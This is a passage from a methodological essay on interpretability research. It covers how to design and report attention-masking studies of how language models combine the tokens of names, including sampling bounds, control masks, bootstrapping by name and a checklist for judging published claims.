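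$$p_{\text{low}}^{\,n} = 0.025, \qquad p_{\text{low}} = 0.025^{1/n}$$

| Successes | Lower bound on the true rate |
|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 2.5% |
| 5 of 5 | 48% |
| 10 of 10 | 69% |
| 20 of 20 | 83% |
| 50 of 50 | 93% |
| 100 of 100 | 96% |

One success in one draw is therefore compatible with a true success rate as low as 2.5%. Twenty successes in twenty draws raise that lower bound to about 83%, so the mask might still fail for as many as one name in six.

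These bounds hold only for random, independent draws. A hand-picked name does not justify even the 2.5% bound, because it shows only that the rate is above zero. Twenty wordings of the France question do not count as twenty names. Running the same query again adds no evidence, since the model gives the same distribution apart from rounding.

### Separating recall from guessing

A correct answer can come from a stored fact, a shortcut or a guess, and a study that mixes them may reach a conclusion that holds for only some of its prompts. Saynova and colleagues built a separate set of prompts for each case. They called a prediction confident if it was among the model's top three for at least five paraphrases of the same query. A prediction that appeared for only one phrasing counted as a guess. For the shortcut set, they used confident predictions about invented people.

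The conditions for exact recall were stricter. The prediction had to be correct and confident, with no sign of a known shortcut, and the subject had to be popular enough, judging by Wikipedia page views, that the model had probably memorised the fact. By this measure, 365 of the 1,209 prompts that earlier researchers had used to study recall were about subjects so obscure that the model was unlikely to know them.

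Saynova and colleagues then corrupted the subject and restored one internal state at a time. For exact recall in GPT-2 XL, restoring the middle MLP layers at the last subject token recovered much of the answer's probability. This peak in recovered probability did not appear for guesses or shortcuts. But when they combined 330 cases of recall, 340 shortcuts and 330 guesses, the average curve still had the peak. An experimenter who saw only that curve would conclude that the model was recalling facts, although 67% of the prompts were shortcuts or guesses.

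Averaging over recalled and shortcut answers would also understate how much recall depends on the name, because blocking attention to the subject greatly lowered the probability of the recalled answers but hardly affected the shortcut answers.

A strict filter of this kind might exclude the France question if "Paris" is the model's default answer to any question about a capital. The model may still know the capital of France, but the question would be a poor test of whether it used the country's name.

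The method uses page views, an indirect measure of what a model has memorised, and Saynova and colleagues acknowledge that its filters miss some shortcuts. Their results also differed between high- and low-probability predictions of the same kind, so a masking study should compare names with similar unmasked probabilities.

### How results change with the prompt

Research on circuits gives some idea of how far a result from one wording extends to others. A circuit is a set of model components and connections that together seem to carry out a task. In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) looked for a separate circuit for each of 1,000 sentences. The task was to choose a singular or plural verb after phrases such as "The book on the table". In GPT-2 small, the sentence templates fell into two groups. Circuits overlapped substantially within each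 group but shared almost no connections across groups.

*Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) tested whether such differences affect what a circuit can do. The researchers used 600 prompts from one variant of a task to find a circuit, then tested that circuit on a second variant. They did this for 136 pairs of variants across four tasks and three models. The circuits often failed to reproduce the model's behaviour on the second variant.

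By contrast, *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (2026) found that some of the same attention heads were active, and produced the same outputs, whether a prompt gave instructions or examples. The tasks included naming a country's capital. Franco (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, found that a model doing the same task in several languages reused components, but the signals passing between them were often specific to one language.

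The results also depend on how researchers combine their prompts. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) repeated their search for circuits on resampled or paraphrased prompts. They then measured the overlap between pairs of circuits, which is the share of connections found in either circuit that appear in both. The overlap averaged 0.80 when they paraphrased the prompts but only 0.56 when they randomly resampled the same prompts. This seems to conflict with Wu and colleagues' result, possibly because Méloux and colleagues built each circuit from many prompts, which could average out differences between templates.

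Even if a mask makes the right answer less likely for every name in a study, it could be causing the same general damage each time, so each name needs a control mask. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* found a similar problem with circuits made of attention heads and MLP layers. The circuits were highly consistent within most tasks, but removing another task's circuit lowered accuracy on a task by about as much as removing that task's own circuit.

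Most of this work concerns whole tasks, whereas combining the letters of a name is one early step. The causal mask makes it possible to study that step separately. If a prompt begins with the name, the hidden states at its letters cannot depend on anything that follows, so they are the same in "France's capital city is" and "France's official language is". Since the model combines the letters in the same way in both prompts, any difference in the effect of the in-group mask must come from how the model uses the name.

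### Designing a better study

The experimenter first defines which names the claim covers. There are only about 200 countries, and most are well known, so a claim about names in general also needs the names of people, cities and companies. The experimenter can sort the names into three bands by frequency, measured by counts in a large collection of text or by Wikipedia page views, and into three bands by number of tokens. Drawing 20 names at random from each of the nine combinations gives a sample of 180.

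Names should be divided by both frequency and length because common names tend to be short. Without rare short names and common long ones, the experimenter could not tell whether frequency or length caused a difference. Length matters much more in some models than in others. In Yang and colleagues' tests, Qwen's highest recovery score fell from 0.86 for two-character tokens to 0.39 for tokens of five or more characters, while Gemma's hardly changed.

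Each name needs prompts about several relations, such as a country's capital, currency, official language and continent. If masking the name affects all four answers, the model has probably lost the name and not just access to one fact. Each relation needs several wordings, with the name early in some and late in others. Four relations and three wordings give 12 prompts per name, or 2,160 for 180 names.

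Before applying any mask, the experimenter checks that the model can recall each fact. The model should answer several paraphrases of the question correctly with the name whole, and the right answer should be much less likely when the prompt contains no name. The experimenter then splits the name into characters and checks again. Some names will fail only this second check. Dropping them limits the study to names that the model is good at rebuilding, so the experimenter should report how many were dropped.

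The experimenter must fix the layers, measures and threshold for success before the main test. Trying thirty ranges of layers and reporting the one with the largest effect will exaggerate that effect. Choosing the layers using a separate set of names is safer. Each prompt then needs an unmasked run, a masked run, a control mask and a baseline without the name. This makes 8,640 runs, and the model only has to predict one token in each.

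The 2,160 prompts are not 2,160 independent pieces of evidence, because prompts about the same name tend to give similar results. If $N$ is the number of prompts, $m$ the number per name and $\rho$ the correlation between results for the same name, the effective sample size is roughly

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

With $m = 12$ and $\rho = 0.5$, the study has the precision of about 330 independent prompts. If all prompts about a name gave identical results, it would have the precision of 180. Saynova and colleagues' data have the same issue, since the 1,322 examples of exact recall in GPT-2 XL cover only 191 facts.

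The solution is to bootstrap whole names. The experimenter randomly draws as many names from each of the nine groups as the group contains, allowing repeats, and includes all of a name's prompts each time it is drawn. The experimenter then calculates the average effect, repeats the process 10,000 times and reports the range that contains the middle 95% of the averages.

Resampling the names can also show how reliable a layer estimate is. The experimenter repeats the start-layer sweep on each resampled set and reports how far the recovery point moves. Méloux and colleagues recommend a similar test for circuits, with at least 100 resamples. They tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if the average overlap exceeds 0.8. They also recommend varying the strength of an intervention, because the amount of noise they added to GPT-2 small affected which components seemed important.

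### An average that describes no name

Suppose a small study tests ten names with 12 prompts each. The table gives the fall in log-odds under the name mask minus the fall under the control mask. All the numbers are invented.

| Names | Fall for each name (nats) | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Five common names | 8, 9, 9, 9, 10 | 9.0 |
| Five rare names | 0, 1, 1, 1, 2 | 1.0 |
| All ten | | 5.0 |

The mask has a very large effect on the common names in the study and a small effect on the rare ones. The average fall is 5 nats, but no name has a fall near 5, so the average does not describe a typical name.

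A confidence interval does not show the two groups. If the experimenter resamples whole names without separating the groups, the interval runs from about 2.5 to 7.5 nats, and none of the ten names falls inside it. Resampling single prompts is more misleading because it counts each name 12 times. If all 12 prompts about a name gave the same result, the interval would shrink to about 4.3 to 5.7 nats, making the estimate look more precise than it is. A plot with one dot per name would show both groups.

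The groups may differ because the model combines the letters of common names inside the span but handles rare names in another way. They may also differ because the rare names contributed little to the answer in the first place. Suppose naming the thing raised the log-odds of the right answer by 10 nats for common names and by 1.25 for rare ones. The mask would then have removed 90% of the contribution for common names and 80% for rare ones, and the two groups would be much more alike than they appear in the table.

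Such percentages are risky for single names. If a name contributed only 0.05 nats and the mask lowered the log-odds by 1 nat, the share removed would be 2,000%. Wu and colleagues found the same problem with a common measure of how badly a circuit reproduces a model's behaviour, where 0 is perfect. Most sentences from one template had low scores, but one scored 20. They traced such extreme scores mainly to division by a very small number, and concluded that the circuits had not failed badly. A masking study should report each name's contribution and the fall in log-odds, both in nats, alongside any percentage.

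### An example of good reporting

Huynh and colleagues' study of irrelevant pictures is a useful example of full reporting. For each mask, they report how many wrong answers it corrected and how many right answers it made wrong. They also give the number of questions, results for each of the five benchmarks, and 95% intervals from 10,000 resamples of the questions.

One of their masks, which stopped every picture from attending to anything before it, corrected 10% of the errors caused by irrelevant pictures, with an interval of 9% to 12%. The figure ranged from 4% on one benchmark to 53% on another. The benchmark with the 4% figure supplied 1,331 of the 2,323 errors, which pulled the overall figure down. Weighting each benchmark equally doubles it to 20%. The same mask also made 57% of the previously correct answers wrong.

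By contrast, blocking attention from all later text to the irrelevant pictures corrected between 44% and 54% of the errors on each benchmark, so the overall figure of 47% is a fair summary.

The interval of 9% to 12% covers only the uncertainty from sampling questions within these five benchmarks, so the result on a sixth could easily fall outside it. Huynh and colleagues measured accuracy in three models but ran the masks in only one, so the evidence about where the interference happens comes from that one model.

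### The case for single examples

Single examples can show patterns that are lost in an average. In the masked France run, the shift towards other capitals raised the possibility that the model was guessing, and an accuracy score would not have shown that shift.

One example is also enough to refute a universal claim. Wu and colleagues tried to make a model favour plural verbs by altering its internal states for one sentence, using a circuit they had found for this purpose in another. The model favoured singular verbs instead. Even if the method worked on average, this case would show that it can have the opposite effect.

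Starting from single cases can also help to find groups. Franco extracted a circuit from each prompt in a single run and found that the circuits formed clear clusters by prompt structure, which differed in how they identified the right name. Averaging the prompts first would have hidden these clusters.

A well-chosen example may represent its template fairly well, since Wu and colleagues found that circuits for sentences from the same template were usually very similar. Effect sizes are less consistent. Méloux and colleagues measured the exact effects of single connections in GPT-2 small and found that, across inputs for the same task, the standard deviation of an effect was about half its average.

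Single examples are therefore most useful for forming a hypothesis, which the experimenter then tests on new names. They are also useful after a larger study, if the report includes a typical case, the strongest case and a failure.

### A checklist for published claims

A reader can put these questions to any claim that masking shows where a model combines names:

1. Which names does the claim cover, and did the researchers draw them at random from a stated list or pick them?
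2. How many different names did they test, as opposed to prompts, and how many did they drop at each stage?
3. Did the model know each fact, and how often would it have given the same answer without the name?
4. Do the tests include rare and common names, short and long ones, and more than one relation and wording?
5. Does the report identify the models, the masked positions and the layers precisely enough for someone else to repeat the test?
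6. Did the researchers choose the layers and measures before the main test, or on separate names?
7. Did a control mask disturb the model by a similar amount, and how much of the effect remained after subtracting it?
8. Do the confidence intervals resample whole names?
9. Does the report show results for each group and each name, including failures, or only an average?
10. Does the wording of the claim match the sample? One query supports "can happen in this model", while "usually happens" needs a random sample of names, and "happens in language models" needs several model families.
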